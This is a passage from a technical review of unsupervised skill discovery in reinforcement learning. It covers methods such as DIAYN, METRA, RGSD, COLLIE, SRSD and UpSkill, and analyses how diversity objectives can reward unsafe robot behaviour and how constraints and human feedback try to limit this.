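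In this example, the Wasserstein distance treats all pairs of states as equally far apart, and the procedure still works. It is complete because it compares each new skill with everything the old ones can produce together. The distances between states affect the order in which the agent finds the corners, which matters if it has to stop early. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing these distances may require strong prior knowledge.

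The result answers the question that Eysenbach and colleagues left open, but the number of corners is still exponential. An environment with 1,022 corners needs 1,022 skills, each from its own round of training. Practical methods use versions of the idea that need less computation. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one that rewards each policy for its Wasserstein distance from the nearest other policy, without considering mixtures.

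### How much a missing corner matters

A corner may be essential for one reward and almost irrelevant for most others. Ji and colleagues therefore looked at the average over random rewards. Each state's reward comes from a bell curve centred on zero, independently of the others and with no state favoured. The agent sees the reward and runs its best skill without further training. They proved that the average return of this skill is at least

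I(S;Z) / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8

or about half the mutual information. This guarantee needs no idealized adaptation step, because the agent only has to choose a skill.

For the three-button environment, one can compute the average return exactly, using a variance of 3 for each state's reward, as Ji and colleagues' formula prescribes for three equally weighted states:

| Skills, used equally often | Mutual information | Return when only state 3 is rewarded | Average return over random rewards |
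|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.684 |
| A, B and C | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.694 |

Leaving out C halves the return on one task but lowers the average over random tasks by less than 2%. The large number of missing corners is therefore a poor measure of how much return an agent loses. The table also shows that a set with less mutual information can have a higher average return. Ji and colleagues make the same point with a different example and describe their result as a bound that cannot rank sets of skills. For A and B, the guaranteed minimum is 0.15, less than a quarter of the actual return.

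The guarantee also depends on every state being equally likely to matter. Ji and colleagues show that if tasks reward only certain states, the mutual information can be arbitrarily large while the benefit of choosing among the skills is close to zero, because the skills may all differ in ways that no task rewards. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for goal-reaching tasks. Mutual information bounds performance on these tasks if pretraining and the tasks use the same measure of outcome, but additional skills may not help if the goals rarely require them.

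Ji and colleagues also extend the geometric picture to empowerment, which they compute over skills rather than fixed action sequences. The empowerment of a state is a kind of radius of the polytope an agent can reach from that state. In a small gridworld with a key that unlocks extra rooms, they rewarded an agent for being in states with high empowerment. It picked up the key and went to the middle of the grid, where it had the largest number of distinguishable skills available. DIAYN improves the skills available from its starting states, but its reward does not encourage the agent to look for better starting states.

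The guarantee fails altogether when states are continuous, as they are for robots. Ji and colleagues prove that an environment can have any number of distinguishable skills whose occupancies all lie within an arbitrarily small region. If a reward changes by at most 1 per metre and all the skills keep a robot within the same centimetre, their average rewards differ by at most 0.01, however many skills there are. The mutual information can therefore grow without limit as skills are added, even though choosing the best skill gains the agent almost nothing.

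## How can skill learning be steered toward behaviour people want?

The more joints a body has, the smaller the share of its distinguishable behaviours that anyone could use. If each of a simulated humanoid's 69 joint angles had only two settings, six angles would allow 2⁶ = 64 poses, enough to tell all 50 of DIAYN's skills apart. All 69 angles would allow about 6 × 10²⁰ poses, almost none of which would help the humanoid cross a room.

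In *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*, Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2025) trained DIAYN and METRA on a humanoid, and neither learned meaningful movements. Under METRA, the arms, legs, torso and head moved independently and arbitrarily. Both methods failed because neither DIAYN's reward for distinguishability nor METRA's reward for distance depends on whether a movement makes sense to a person. Someone has to supply that information, either through a few decisions before training or through many judgements during it.

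### Choosing what counts as a difference

Eysenbach and colleagues suggest a simple change to DIAYN, which is to give the discriminator only part of the state. They were concerned that the number of possible skills might grow exponentially with the number of state variables, so that DIAYN would miss the ones a task needs. If f(s) is the part a person selects, the discriminator maximizes

E[ln q(z|f(s))]

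In the task where the Ant had to visit five waypoints, f(s) was the robot's centre of mass, so holding the legs differently in the same spot no longer earned a reward.

Restricting the discriminator to part of the state reduces the variety of skills. Suppose four skills combine two gaits with two destinations. A discriminator given the whole state can identify all four, so the mutual information is ln 4 = 1.39 nats. If it is given only the position, it can distinguish only the destinations, and the mutual information drops to ln 2 = 0.69 nats. The agent can get back to 1.39 nats by finding two more destinations, and it gains nothing by using more than one gait to reach them.

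This version, "DIAYN+prior", earned more reward on the waypoints than plain DIAYN. Eysenbach and colleagues call the result unsurprising because it comes from more supervision, and they didn't use the restriction in any other experiment. The restriction also doesn't ensure wide coverage. When Park and colleagues later restricted DIAYN's discriminator in the same way, the Ant stayed near its starting point. Choosing features also only determines which variables should differ between skills, so it can't express a preference for north over south.

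Some differences between states are hard to express as a list of variables. *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (2024) therefore uses a large language model to compare states by their descriptions in words, and the agent learns skills that maximize this "language-distance". The paper proves that language-distance is a pseudometric, meaning it behaves like an ordinary distance except that two different states can be at distance zero. Two poses with the same description can therefore be treated as identical, even if a discriminator could easily tell them apart. The user can also write a prompt that limits which kinds of difference count.

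A prompt takes little effort to write, but the method also relies on the language model to determine which differences matter, using what it learned from human text. In a later paper, Rho and colleagues add that such guidance is too general for bodies with many joints. Seungeun Rho is the first author of both papers, so he is partly criticising his own earlier method, but also arguing for the newer one. The objection is plausible, because a phrase such as "walking forwards" leaves most of the 69 joint angles unspecified.

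### Starting from recorded movements

Rho and colleagues give the agent examples instead. Their method, RGSD, starts with 20 motion-capture recordings of walking, running, sidestepping, moving backwards and punching. Before the humanoid starts moving, an encoder network μ learns to turn each recorded state into a vector of length 1. Contrastive training aligns vectors from the same recording and separates those from different recordings, so that ideally each recording ends up with its own direction.

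RGSD then uses DIAYN's reward with this encoder in place of the discriminator. The encoder's probability for skill z is proportional to exp(κμ(s)·z), where κ is a fixed number, so the reward is

r = κμ(s)·z + constant

If z is the direction of the walking recording, the agent gets the highest reward in states that the encoder maps to that direction, including every state in the recording. RGSD's encoder thus fixes what some of the skills should look like before the policy starts learning, whereas DIAYN's discriminator learns to recognize whatever the skills do.

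This reward alone doesn't require the humanoid to walk. With a perfect encoder, every state in the walking recording has the same arrow, so holding one pose from the walk would earn as much per step as walking. But RGSD also ends the episode when the body strays too far from the recording, which presumably forces the humanoid to keep up. As with the Hopper, the rule for ending episodes partly specifies the behaviour.

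Training alternates between imitation and discovery. During discovery, the agent draws z at random from all directions, and a copy of the encoder keeps learning while a penalty holds it close to the original. Both modes train the same policy and start from recorded poses, so what the humanoid learns by imitation carries over to the new skills. Given a recording of sidestepping to the right, the humanoid learned to sidestep while turning by different amounts, and given a punch at one target, it learned to punch at many.

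Rho and colleagues tested how well the new skills kept the style of the recordings by drawing values of z close to a recording's direction. They measured the distance between the statistics of the recorded and generated movements, where lower is better. For CALM, a method based on imitation, the recording's exact direction gave a distance of 1.4 for walking and 13.9 for running, but nearby directions gave 15.5 and 26.7, while RGSD's scores stayed stable. RGSD had no clear lead in exact imitation. It followed the recorded body positions more closely than Meta-Motivo, another imitation method, on four of the five types of movement, but Meta-Motivo's movements were more natural on four of the five.

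In another test, a meta-controller had to bring the humanoid to random goals in a 20-by-20-metre arena while sidestepping or moving backwards. Only RGSD consistently kept to the required style over three random seeds. When the goal lay ahead and the humanoid had to move backwards, RGSD took a long detour, whereas Meta-Motivo walked forwards. The sidestepping and backward recordings contained no turns, so the agent must have learned to turn during discovery.

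RGSD learns only skills that are close to the movements in its recordings. The user can draw z from a wider range around a recording's direction, but the movements then resemble the recording less. Each new skill is a variation on one kind of movement, and Rho and colleagues leave combinations such as punching while walking for later work. The method also needs recordings that suit the robot's body. It uses DIAYN rather than METRA because METRA's reward for a full walking cycle is zero when the state leaves out the robot's location. The cycle ends in the same pose it began with, so without the location its start and end states are the same.

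### Marking clips as good or bad

People without recordings of the behaviour they want may still recognize it when they see it. In *COLLIE*, Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026) have a labeller rate short clips as good, neutral or bad during training. COLLIE builds on METRA, whose map φ places consecutive states close together. Luan and colleagues call this map "semantically coherent", although it involves no language. They assume that people judge moments close together in time similarly, so a label on one state also gives the agent information about states nearby on the map.

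For each state s, COLLIE finds the distance on the map to the nearest state marked bad (d₀), neutral (d₁) and good (d₂). It then computes the weight

w(s) = (e^(−d₁) + 2e^(−d₂)) / (e^(−d₀) + e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₂))

and multiplies METRA's reward by it. At a state marked bad, with the nearest neutral and good labels 5 units away, w is 0.02. At a state marked good, with the others 5 units away, it is 1.98. The same movement on the map therefore earns about 100 times as much in the good area as in the bad one.

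In one test, the Ant was supposed to explore only to the north. In another, it had to avoid hazardous areas. The score is the number of permitted squares of floor that the skills visited, minus the number of forbidden ones, averaged over five seeds:

| Method | Explore only to the north | Avoid hazardous areas |
|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | −4 | 4 |
| METRA | −1,426 | 1,179 |
| COLLIE with 40 labelled clips | 1,333 | 1,149 |
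| COLLIE with weights written by hand | 1,381 | 1,296 |

DIAYN's scores are close to zero because its Ant hardly left its starting point. METRA's Ant went everywhere, which greatly lowered its score in the first test but not in the second. In the second test, METRA did as well without labels as COLLIE did with them, so labels matter most when much of the reachable floor is unwanted.

A person could label forty clips of 20 steps each with little work. With only ten clips, the score in the first test fell to 801 and varied widely between seeds. But a program produced all these labels by applying the task's rules, so the experiment shows how much a few consistent labels can help, not how well people would provide them. Luan and colleagues also randomised labels near the boundary, which lowered the score to 1,084 at the highest noise level they tried.

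A method that trains a separate classifier on feedback collected in the same way scored 1,307 in the first test, about the same as COLLIE, but did much worse when the Ant had to stay within a set range (−428, against 362 for COLLIE). With so few labels, using distances on a map that the agent has to learn anyway seems more reliable than training another network.

### Comparing clips or naming them

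Another way to collect judgements is to show a person two clips and ask which is better. A *preference model* is a network that learns from these choices. It gives each step of a clip a score, and the scores add up to totals R₁ and R₂ for the two clips. In the standard form, the model's probability that the person prefers the first clip is

P = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

With totals of 2 and 1, this probability is 0.73. Training reduces the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. This loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first clip and 1.31 if they chose the second, so an unexpected choice changes the network more. After enough comparisons, the score per step can serve as a reward.

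*Controlled Diversity with Preference* (2023) brought this idea to skill discovery. As Luan and colleagues summarize it, the method uses a preference model to identify the regions that people prefer and directs skill discovery towards them. A second method by the same authors, from 2025, uses preferences to align the skills themselves with human values. In general, guidance of this kind enters the objective as an extra term:

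objective = diversity + λ × preference score

The larger λ is, the more diversity the agent gives up for a higher score.

*Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) reports that skills learned from human preferences are often aligned but too similar, such as many ways of running forwards and nothing else. A single score ranks all behaviours on one scale, so if people prefer running to jumping, it favours running even when they would like the robot to do both. One can ask separately about each kind of behaviour, but with 16 kinds, most pairs of clips contain no example of the kind in question. The paper proves that the chance of learning something about a wanted behaviour from one comparison shrinks in proportion to 1/C, where C is the number of kinds.

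Their alternative, SRSD, asks the person to name what a clip shows, for example "running", or to mark it as irrelevant. A network learns to predict these names. Its formula has the same form as the preference model's, except that the names compete with each other instead of the clips. Each skill's z also specifies one of the wanted names, c, and the agent receives the reward

r = ln p(c|s,a)

This reward closely resembles DIAYN's ln q(z|s), except that a person decides what SRSD's names mean, whereas DIAYN's skill labels mean whatever the skills come to do. SRSD divides the skills evenly among the names, so the agent can't learn only the easiest behaviour. SRSD also uses rewards for diversity and exploration, and it adds the name-based reward to them with a weight that starts at zero and grows as labels come in.

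Hussonnois and colleagues tested both kinds of feedback in a circular room with 2 to 16 target sectors. Skills learned from comparisons covered the sectors much less well once there were four or more, while those learned from names covered them more evenly.

However, labels are informative only if the agent does something worth naming. When SRSD chose clips at random, only 15% of the labels on the Quadruped and 2% on the Hopper named a wanted behaviour. SRSD therefore uses its own predictions to choose clips that probably show a wanted behaviour, which raised the share above 50% on every robot. The agent still has to perform a rare behaviour before anyone can label it, so human labels don't replace exploration.

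The robot experiments used 1,400 simulated labels per run. In a small test of human labelling, the researchers themselves gave 400 labels for a room with four sectors. This took 12 sessions of 90 seconds, or less than three seconds per label. The resulting skills looked similar to those from simulated labels, although the two sets of labels disagreed 30% of the time. The test suggests that labelling is quick, but the labellers knew the method, and static pictures of a path are easier to label than a four-legged robot's movements.

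Such pretraining may no longer count as unsupervised. DIAYN's clearly did, because it did not use the task's reward. Choosing the centre of mass as a feature makes pretraining less clearly unsupervised, since it makes skills for moving around more likely before the agent sees a waypoint. In SRSD's robot experiments, the wanted behaviours were the test tasks themselves, and the simulated labels came from those tasks' rewards, so the agent learned about the test tasks during pretraining.

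After fine-tuning, SRSD, which Hussonnois and colleagues accurately call a human-in-the-loop method, was more likely than not to beat each of the other methods, including CIC, on a randomly chosen task. The comparison with CIC mainly shows that information about the tasks helps, because CIC received no labels. The 2025 preference method is a fairer comparison because it received the same number of judgements as SRSD. SRSD was reliably better than that method after fine-tuning, but before fine-tuning its advantage was within the margin of error.

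### Adding a reward for correct answers

For some tasks, a program can check whether a result is correct. *UpSkill* uses such a check to train language models on mathematics problems, and adds a mutual information term to make repeated attempts differ. It measures success by *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If a model solves a problem half the time and its five attempts are independent, pass@5 is 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%. If all five attempts are copies of one answer, pass@5 is only 50%. Training for correctness alone can push a model towards repeating the same answer.

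Strategies that succeed at different rates can raise pass@k even when the average success rate stays the same. Two independent attempts that each succeed with probability 0.5 give a pass@2 of 75%. If one succeeds with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but pass@2 is 91%. The paper uses this reasoning to prove that pass@k must improve by an amount that grows with the mutual information between strategy and response. The proof assumes that the strategies together produce the same responses as the original model, and that strategies with different responses also have different success rates. The second assumption can easily fail, since a solution in Spanish may be right as often as the same solution in English.

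UpSkill tells the model which strategy to use by putting a short prefix such as "Strategy 3" before the question. There are usually five strategies, and training draws them equally often. Language models write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For a response with tokens y₁, y₂, …, the added reward is

r_MI = Σ ln [p(yₜ | x, z, earlier tokens) / p̄(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)]

where x is the question, z is the strategy and p̄ is the average of the five strategies' probabilities for that token. If a token has a probability of 0.5 under the chosen strategy and 0.1 under each of the others, the average is 0.18 and the token earns ln(0.5/0.18) = 1.02 nats. Unlike a robot's simulator, a language model outputs the probability of everything it writes. UpSkill can therefore score the same response under all five prefixes and needs no discriminator.

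The paper describes this sum as an estimate of the mutual information, but it can be far too high. With five strategies, the mutual information can't exceed ln 5 = 1.61 nats, yet the paper reports an average of 8.05 late in training for one of its models. This happens because p̄ weights all five strategies equally at every token, even after earlier tokens have revealed which one is in use. For example, if one strategy always writes "A A" and a second always writes "B B", the mutual information is ln 2 = 0.69 nats, but the formula counts it once per token and gives 1.39. Like DIAYN's reward at every state, r_MI therefore rewards the model for staying recognizable throughout. The proof about pass@k concerns the true mutual information, not this sum.

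The full reward is

r = correctness + α × r_MI − β × (departure from the original model)

In the main experiments, β was zero. The models trained on 2,000 school-level word problems from a dataset called GSM8K and then answered 500 new ones. The table gives pass@1 and pass@5 in percent:

| Model | Original | Correctness only | Correctness and r_MI | r_MI only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5–7B | 53.4 / 86.0 | 58.5 / 89.8 | 64.7 / 93.0 | 61.6 / 91.2 |
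| Llama 3.1–8B | 77.0 / 90.4 | 84.2 / 93.2 | 78.0 / 94.0 | 75.2 / 91.2 |
| R1-Distilled 1.5B | 31.2 / 70.4 | 36.2 / 75.6 | 20.4 / 60.6 | 21.8 / 62.0 |

Only Qwen clearly benefited. Llama's pass@5 was 0.8 points higher than with training for correctness alone, a difference of four questions out of 500, but its pass@1 was six points lower. The smallest model got worse on both measures. These results are the best from several settings and leave out runs that collapsed. On a programming test, the models trained with r_MI generally did no better than those trained without it.

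A smaller experiment shows the trade-off between diversity and accuracy more clearly. A tiny model had to combine two digits to make a third. Adding r_MI raised its pass@5 from 79% to 90% but lowered its pass@1 from 79% to 39%. Pass@5 rose because different strategies used different operations. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the user can check all five answers.

The collapsed runs had the same problem as the humanoid, but in text. They often collapsed because the model learned a different kind of gibberish for each strategy, which is easy to recognize but never correct. Even in runs that didn't collapse, the strategies didn't always differ mathematically. One Qwen model's strategies included answering in Spanish, in Chinese and in the syntax of a programming language.

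Only UpSkill's added term is unsupervised, although the paper calls UpSkill "an unsupervised method". UpSkill also trains the model with a correctness reward, computed by comparing each response with a reference answer. This part is ordinary reinforcement learning on a task.

The runs with r_MI alone come closer to learning without a reward, and they raised Qwen's pass@5 by more than training for correctness alone did. However, training often collapsed, so the paper reports results from the last version saved before the collapse, after 800 of 2,000 steps for Qwen and 200 for Llama. Penalizing departures from the original model made training more stable. With this penalty, and without using correct answers in training, pass@5 was 90.0% for Qwen, 92.8% for Llama and 71.2% for the smallest model, all above the original models. The penalty helps because the original models had already learned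 to write sensible solutions from text written by people. An untrained humanoid has no sensible behaviour to stay close to, so RGSD needs recordings.

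## Does anything in the objective make skills safe?

DIAYN's reward doesn't depend on whether a movement does damage or makes sense to a person, because the mutual information it is based on measures only how well states identify the skill. Luan and colleagues observe that unsupervised skill discovery often produces hazardous behaviour, which they attribute to exploring all regions alike.

### The same information from a harmful state

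Mutual information is independent of harm for the same reason that it is independent of distance, which is that reversible transformations of the states don't change it. For any rule σ that exchanges states one for one,

I(σ(S);Z) = I(S;Z)

Suppose skill 7 always takes a robot to a carpet and skill 8 always takes it to a bare floor. If we replace the carpet with a pile of broken glass that the robot can reach just as easily, a retrained discriminator identifies skill 7 as often as before, so the mutual information is the same. A harmful state may be physically harder to reach or to stay in, but then the agent avoids it because of that difficulty, not because it is harmful.

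METRA's objective depends on the distances between states, so swapping states does change it. But those distances don't measure harm. If a busy road is further away than the garden path, METRA gives more reward for reaching the road.

DIAYN can even reward an agent for entering a harmful region. Imagine five regions that an observer can always tell apart, one of them harmful, and five equally likely skills that can each stay in any region. If every skill has its own region, the mutual information is ln 5 = 1.61 nats. If no skill enters the harmful region, at least two skills must share one of the other four. Seeing the shared region leaves ln 2 nats of uncertainty, and this happens two-fifths of the time, so the mutual information is at most

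ln 5 − (2/5) ln 2 = 1.33 nats

Sending one skill into the harmful region therefore gains 0.28 nats per step, averaged over the five skills. Avoiding the region would be better only if the penalty for being there exceeded 1.39 nats per step, because the penalty applies to only one of the five skills.

With four skills, the agent can avoid the harmful region and still reach the maximum of ln 4 = 1.39 nats, because there are four harmless regions. But the objective does not favor those regions, and four of the five ways to choose four regions include the harmful one.

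A robot with continuous states is usually closer to the second case, because its states allow many more distinguishable skills than it learns. The incentive to enter harmful regions returns when harmless states are hard to reach or when the number of skills grows.

### Damage that hides a skill and damage that marks it

Some kinds of damage reduce the pseudo-reward. If every skill breaks the robot's camera equally often, z can't be inferred from a black image, and the average reward for those images is at most 0. Ending an episode when the agent falls also discourages falling, as in the Hopper environment.

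These exceptions are narrow. Suppose that only skill 7 breaks the camera. A black image then identifies skill 7, and with 50 skills the robot can earn 3.91 nats at every later step. If the camera breaks at step 10 of 1,000, the robot can earn up to 3,873 nats over the rest of the episode. Smashing a vase has the same effect if the robot can see the pieces, and it takes no further effort to stay recognizable, as holding a pose would.

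In a simulator, the reset repairs the camera before the next episode. On a physical robot, the camera stays broken, so later skills all produce black images and earn no reward. The learning algorithm still doesn't discourage skill 7, because it credits an action only with rewards from the same episode.

A designer can add a term that penalizes harm, but must get its sign right. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025), which uses human preferences to guide skills, warns that a negative weight on the preference term can produce skills contrary to human values. The diversity term is the same whether that weight is positive or negative.

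### Limiting what a skill may change

One can limit how much of the world a skill changes instead of listing harmful states. *Focused Skill Discovery* (Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen, 2025) assumes that the state is a list of separate variables, such as the agent's position and whether each plant is intact. Each skill has one or more target variables, and a change to any other variable is a *side effect*. The paper measures a skill's side effects as the expected number of non-target variables that differ between its first and last states. For example, if a skill fetches a tool and returns, and it always tramples one plant and tramples another half the time, it has 1.5 side effects.

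Their method can modify several skill-learning algorithms. For DIAYN with a single target variable sᵢ, the reward becomes

r = ln q(z|sᵢ) − ln p(z) − penalty

The discriminator receives only the target variable. The penalty grows as the other variables move away from their values at the start of the skill. In the experiments with DIAYN, each of these variables could add as much as 10 to the penalty. With 16 equally likely skills, the rest of the reward can't exceed ln 16 ≈ 2.77, so the penalty at any step where a plant is trampled is always larger than the reward for being recognizable.

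Colaço Carr and colleagues tested this in three gridworlds, using tables instead of neural networks. In FourRooms, the agent collects four tools. In ForageWorld, it collects resources and destroys any of three plants it walks over. In MudWorld, the treasure lies in a patch of mud, and the agent spreads mud over clean cells until it washes in a puddle. They judged side effects by looking at the skills' paths and by setting tasks that limited the damage.

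Focused skills often returned to their starting point after collecting an object, because position was not their target. Focused skills also made exploration more efficient. Colaço Carr and colleagues counted the final states an agent could reach by running skills one after another in FourRooms. On a measure that combines the results for different numbers of skills, focusing improved DIAYN by a factor of 2.7, LSD by 3.0 and Variational Intrinsic Control by 5.3.

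In ForageWorld, an agent then had to collect two units of each resource without destroying a plant. In MudWorld, it had to collect the treasure while dirtying fewer than five cells. Over 50 training runs, agents with focused skills learned these tasks, while agents with ordinary skills failed. Agents with focused skills still respected the limits on damage when the task reward no longer included them. In MudWorld, focused skills trained without the penalty failed, so giving each skill a target was not enough.

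The results depend on which targets the researchers chose for the skills beforehand. In ForageWorld, four skills targeted a resource, twelve targeted the agent's position, and none targeted a plant. A skill that targeted a plant could have earned its reward by destroying it, since changes to a target variable carry no penalty. The definition also ignores damage to anything outside the list of variables, and it treats moving a cup the same as breaking it.

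An earlier method called DUSDi, from *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2024), also divides skills by state variable. Colaço Carr and colleagues describe it as maximizing the mutual information between each component of z and its own variable, while minimizing the mutual information between that component and the other variables.

Colaço Carr and colleagues object that this encourages skills to have the same effect on other variables, which need not be no effect. Their example is a robot arm that may knock over a cup of coffee while moving its gripper. With two equally likely gripper skills, the possibilities are:

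| Which skills knock over the cup | Information between skill and cup, in nats | Average side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0 | 1 |

DUSDi penalizes the agent only when one skill is careless and the other isn't, so the agent can remove the penalty by making both careless. Minimizing mutual information, like maximizing it, doesn't distinguish an upright cup from a spilled one.

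In FourRooms, DUSDi's skills did about as well as focused skills. In ForageWorld, they destroyed plants on the way to resources, and in MudWorld they left the agent muddy and never solved the task. The developers of focused skills ran these tests, and only in small gridworlds. The results show that the coffee-cup problem can occur, but not how common it is on robots.

### Keeping a separate cost under a limit

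A fixed penalty has to be large enough to outweigh the gain from a harmful skill. In the five-region example, one can calculate that 1.39 nats is the threshold, but for a robot the right number is usually unknown. Constrained skill learning adjusts the penalty during training. The designer defines a cost, such as 1 for every step in which a gripper presses too hard, and a limit d on its average. The agent then maximizes

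diversity − λ × (average cost − d)

The number λ is a *Lagrange multiplier*. Like METRA's multiplier, it rises while the average is above the limit and falls otherwise. If the limit is 5 violations per episode and the agent averages 12, λ keeps growing until the penalty for violations exceeds what the agent gains from them.

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2023) applied a related idea to simulated robot arms in *Safety-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*. They observe that skill discovery encourages exploratory, dynamic behaviour, so a large share of the skills can be dangerous. Their method adds a *safety critic*, a network that can model any safety constraint a user defines, and uses it to regularize the diversity reward. They report promising results on later tasks with the constraints satisfied. A nearly identical abstract appears under the title *Safety-Guaranteed Skill Discovery for Robot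 Manipulation Tasks*, but "guaranteed" is too strong because a learned critic can be wrong.

The effect of the limit also depends on which steps the average includes. Suppose at most 2% of all steps may be dangerous, averaged over 50 equally likely skills. One skill can then be dangerous at every step if the other 49 never are.

*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by applying the limit to each skill. Its method, URSA, trained a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 joints, directly on the hardware for five hours. A person defines a set of safe states, in this case upright postures. The cost is zero or less inside this set and positive outside it. The expected discounted sum of future costs, C(s,z), must be at most zero for every state s and skill z.

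A network sets the multiplier λ separately for each state and skill, at a value between 0 and 1. Leaving out the term that keeps the robot close to the requested skill, the policy maximizes

(1 − λ)V − λC

where V is the expected future reward. With λ at 0, only the reward matters, and with λ at 1, only safety does. URSA also records only safe states as examples of skills to practise.

The limit is only as strict as the cost function. If the function assigns −1 to safe states and +1 to unsafe states, a skill could spend half its time in unsafe states and still average zero. Even with a stricter cost function, the limit applies to an expected value that a network estimates, so it doesn't rule out a fall while the robot is learning.

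In URSA, the robot also received a reward for moving forwards while remaining stable, so the method is not reward-free. A person still had to bring the robot back when it left the training area. The main comparisons measure the robot's reward and the variety of its joint positions, not how often it fell.

### What physical quadrupeds needed

Three other groups put learned skills on four-legged robots after training them in simulation. They are Atanassov, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Skill Discovery*, Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Divide, Discover, Deploy*, and Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*. None of the four groups relied on a diversity reward alone:

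| Work | Robot | What the designers added |
|---|---|---|
| Atanassov and colleagues | ANYmal | Rewards or penalties for energy use, smoothness, time with feet in the air, a level body, body height and unwanted contacts |
| Grillotti and colleagues | Unitree A1 | A reward for moving forwards stably, and a cost limit for leaving upright postures |
| Cathomen and colleagues | ANYmal-D | A reward for a stable stance, and penalties on joint torques, joint speeds and exceeding joint limits |
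| Cui and colleagues | Unitree A1 | Penalties for vertical speed, rolling and pitching, torque, joint acceleration, abrupt changes of action and collisions |

Atanassov and colleagues consider the skills of LSD and METRA too aggressive for most hardware, because both methods always reward moving further. The constraint in their title is LSD's limit on distances on the map, not a safety limit. Their change is to match the length of z as well as its direction:

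r = 1 / (1 + σ‖Nv − z‖²)

Here v is the movement on the map in one step, N is the number of steps in an episode and σ is a scaling factor. In a 300-step episode, the robot earns the most reward by moving 0.17 per step on the map if z has length 50, or 0.03 if z has length 10. The real ANYmal used these skills to walk to two targets in turn and stop at each.

This brings back the kind of length penalty that LSD had dropped. It still doesn't force the robot to go slowly, because a robot can move much further in the real world than on the map. Atanassov and colleagues explain that the robot didn't do this in practice because the extra rewards made it prefer standing still to vigorous movement. They found these rewards unnecessary for diversity, but the gentle skills partly depended on them.

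Cathomen and colleagues write that intrinsic rewards give no feedback on whether behaviour is safe, stable or physically feasible. They train a robot using METRA for its position and DIAYN for variables such as its heading, and add a "style" reward for a stable posture. The policy takes the weight on this style reward as an input, so an operator can raise the weight when the robot should stay close to a safe stance.

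In simulation with five seeds, adding the style reward reduced forbidden contact by the robot's thighs from 4.04% of steps to 0.03%. Body contact fell from 0.46% to 0.00%, and shank contact from 0.75% to 0.12%. The skills also became easier to tell apart.

The added rewards did not carry over to new objects. When Cathomen and colleagues included the position of a 10-kilogram box among the variables that skills should vary, the simulated robot often moved the box by colliding with it forcefully and unsafely. A diversity reward computed from the box's position encourages the robot to move the box, however hard the robot hits it. In another simulation, which had obstacles, the robot explored but didn't learn to avoid them.

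Cui and colleagues trained 100 skills with three discriminators, which used the robot's velocities, tilt and joints. The diversity reward can therefore reach ln 100 = 4.61 per step, while the penalty for a collision is 1. A skill that was recognizable only because it kept one part of the robot in collision could still gain 3.61 per step, so the penalty discourages collisions but doesn't rule them out.

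They also varied friction, masses, motor strength and delays during training and randomly pushed the simulated robot, to expose the policy to conditions it may meet on the hardware. They report that the skills work reliably on the real A1, but support this with photographs rather than a count of falls.

### Chained skills and changed conditions

Skills with low safety penalties in training can still be unsafe in combination. Kim and colleagues claim that a meta-controller can combine their skills without considering safety again. This is true only if each skill is safe from whatever state the previous one ended in. A skill for turning may be safe from a standstill but tip the robot over at a run. With 50 skills there are 2,450 ordered pairs of different skills, and training may include few examples of each. Cathomen and colleagues switch skills several times within an episode, which covers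 some of these transitions.

Even if each run of a skill has only an independent 1% chance of an accident, a sequence of 100 runs has a 63% chance of at least one. Chaining focused skills creates a further problem, because each skill's side effects are measured from the state in which that skill starts. If one skill breaks a cup, the broken cup is part of the next skill's baseline.

The navigation test by Cathomen and colleagues illustrates the difference between single skills and combinations. A meta-controller used pretrained skills to reach targets up to 15 metres away over rough ground in simulation. All the skill sets had been trained with the style reward and the penalties:

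| Skills used by the meta-controller | Reached the goal | Ended in a body collision |
|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | 3% | 0% |
| METRA | 30% | 38% |
| METRA for position, DIAYN for heading | 80% | 1% |

DIAYN's skills were safe on this measure mainly because they rarely travelled far, and 97% of episodes ran out of time. METRA's skills travelled further and collided far more often, although the results varied greatly between seeds. Even the best set had collisions in about 1% of episodes, though its rate of body contact had rounded to zero in the earlier test. At 50 decisions per second, a 30-second episode has 1,500 steps, so a collision risk of 0.001% per step would cause a collision in about 1.5% of episodes.

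A learned cost estimate can also become invalid when the robot or its surroundings change. Grillotti and colleagues disabled joints and whole legs, then let the robot try skills until it found one that still worked. URSA did better than the comparison methods in three of five kinds of damage on the real robot, and in one case it recovered within eight attempts. But each attempt used a skill learned before the damage, so the skill's safety record no longer applied. The discriminator's confidence wouldn't have been a reliable warning either, because it can be high even far from the training data.

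Grillotti and colleagues suggest that robots could learn the boundaries of safe behaviour from data instead of relying on a fixed definition. That could help when conditions change, but the robot would need examples of both safe and unsafe behaviour. Unless the unsafe examples can come from a simulator or earlier accidents, the robot has to produce them itself by behaving unsafely.
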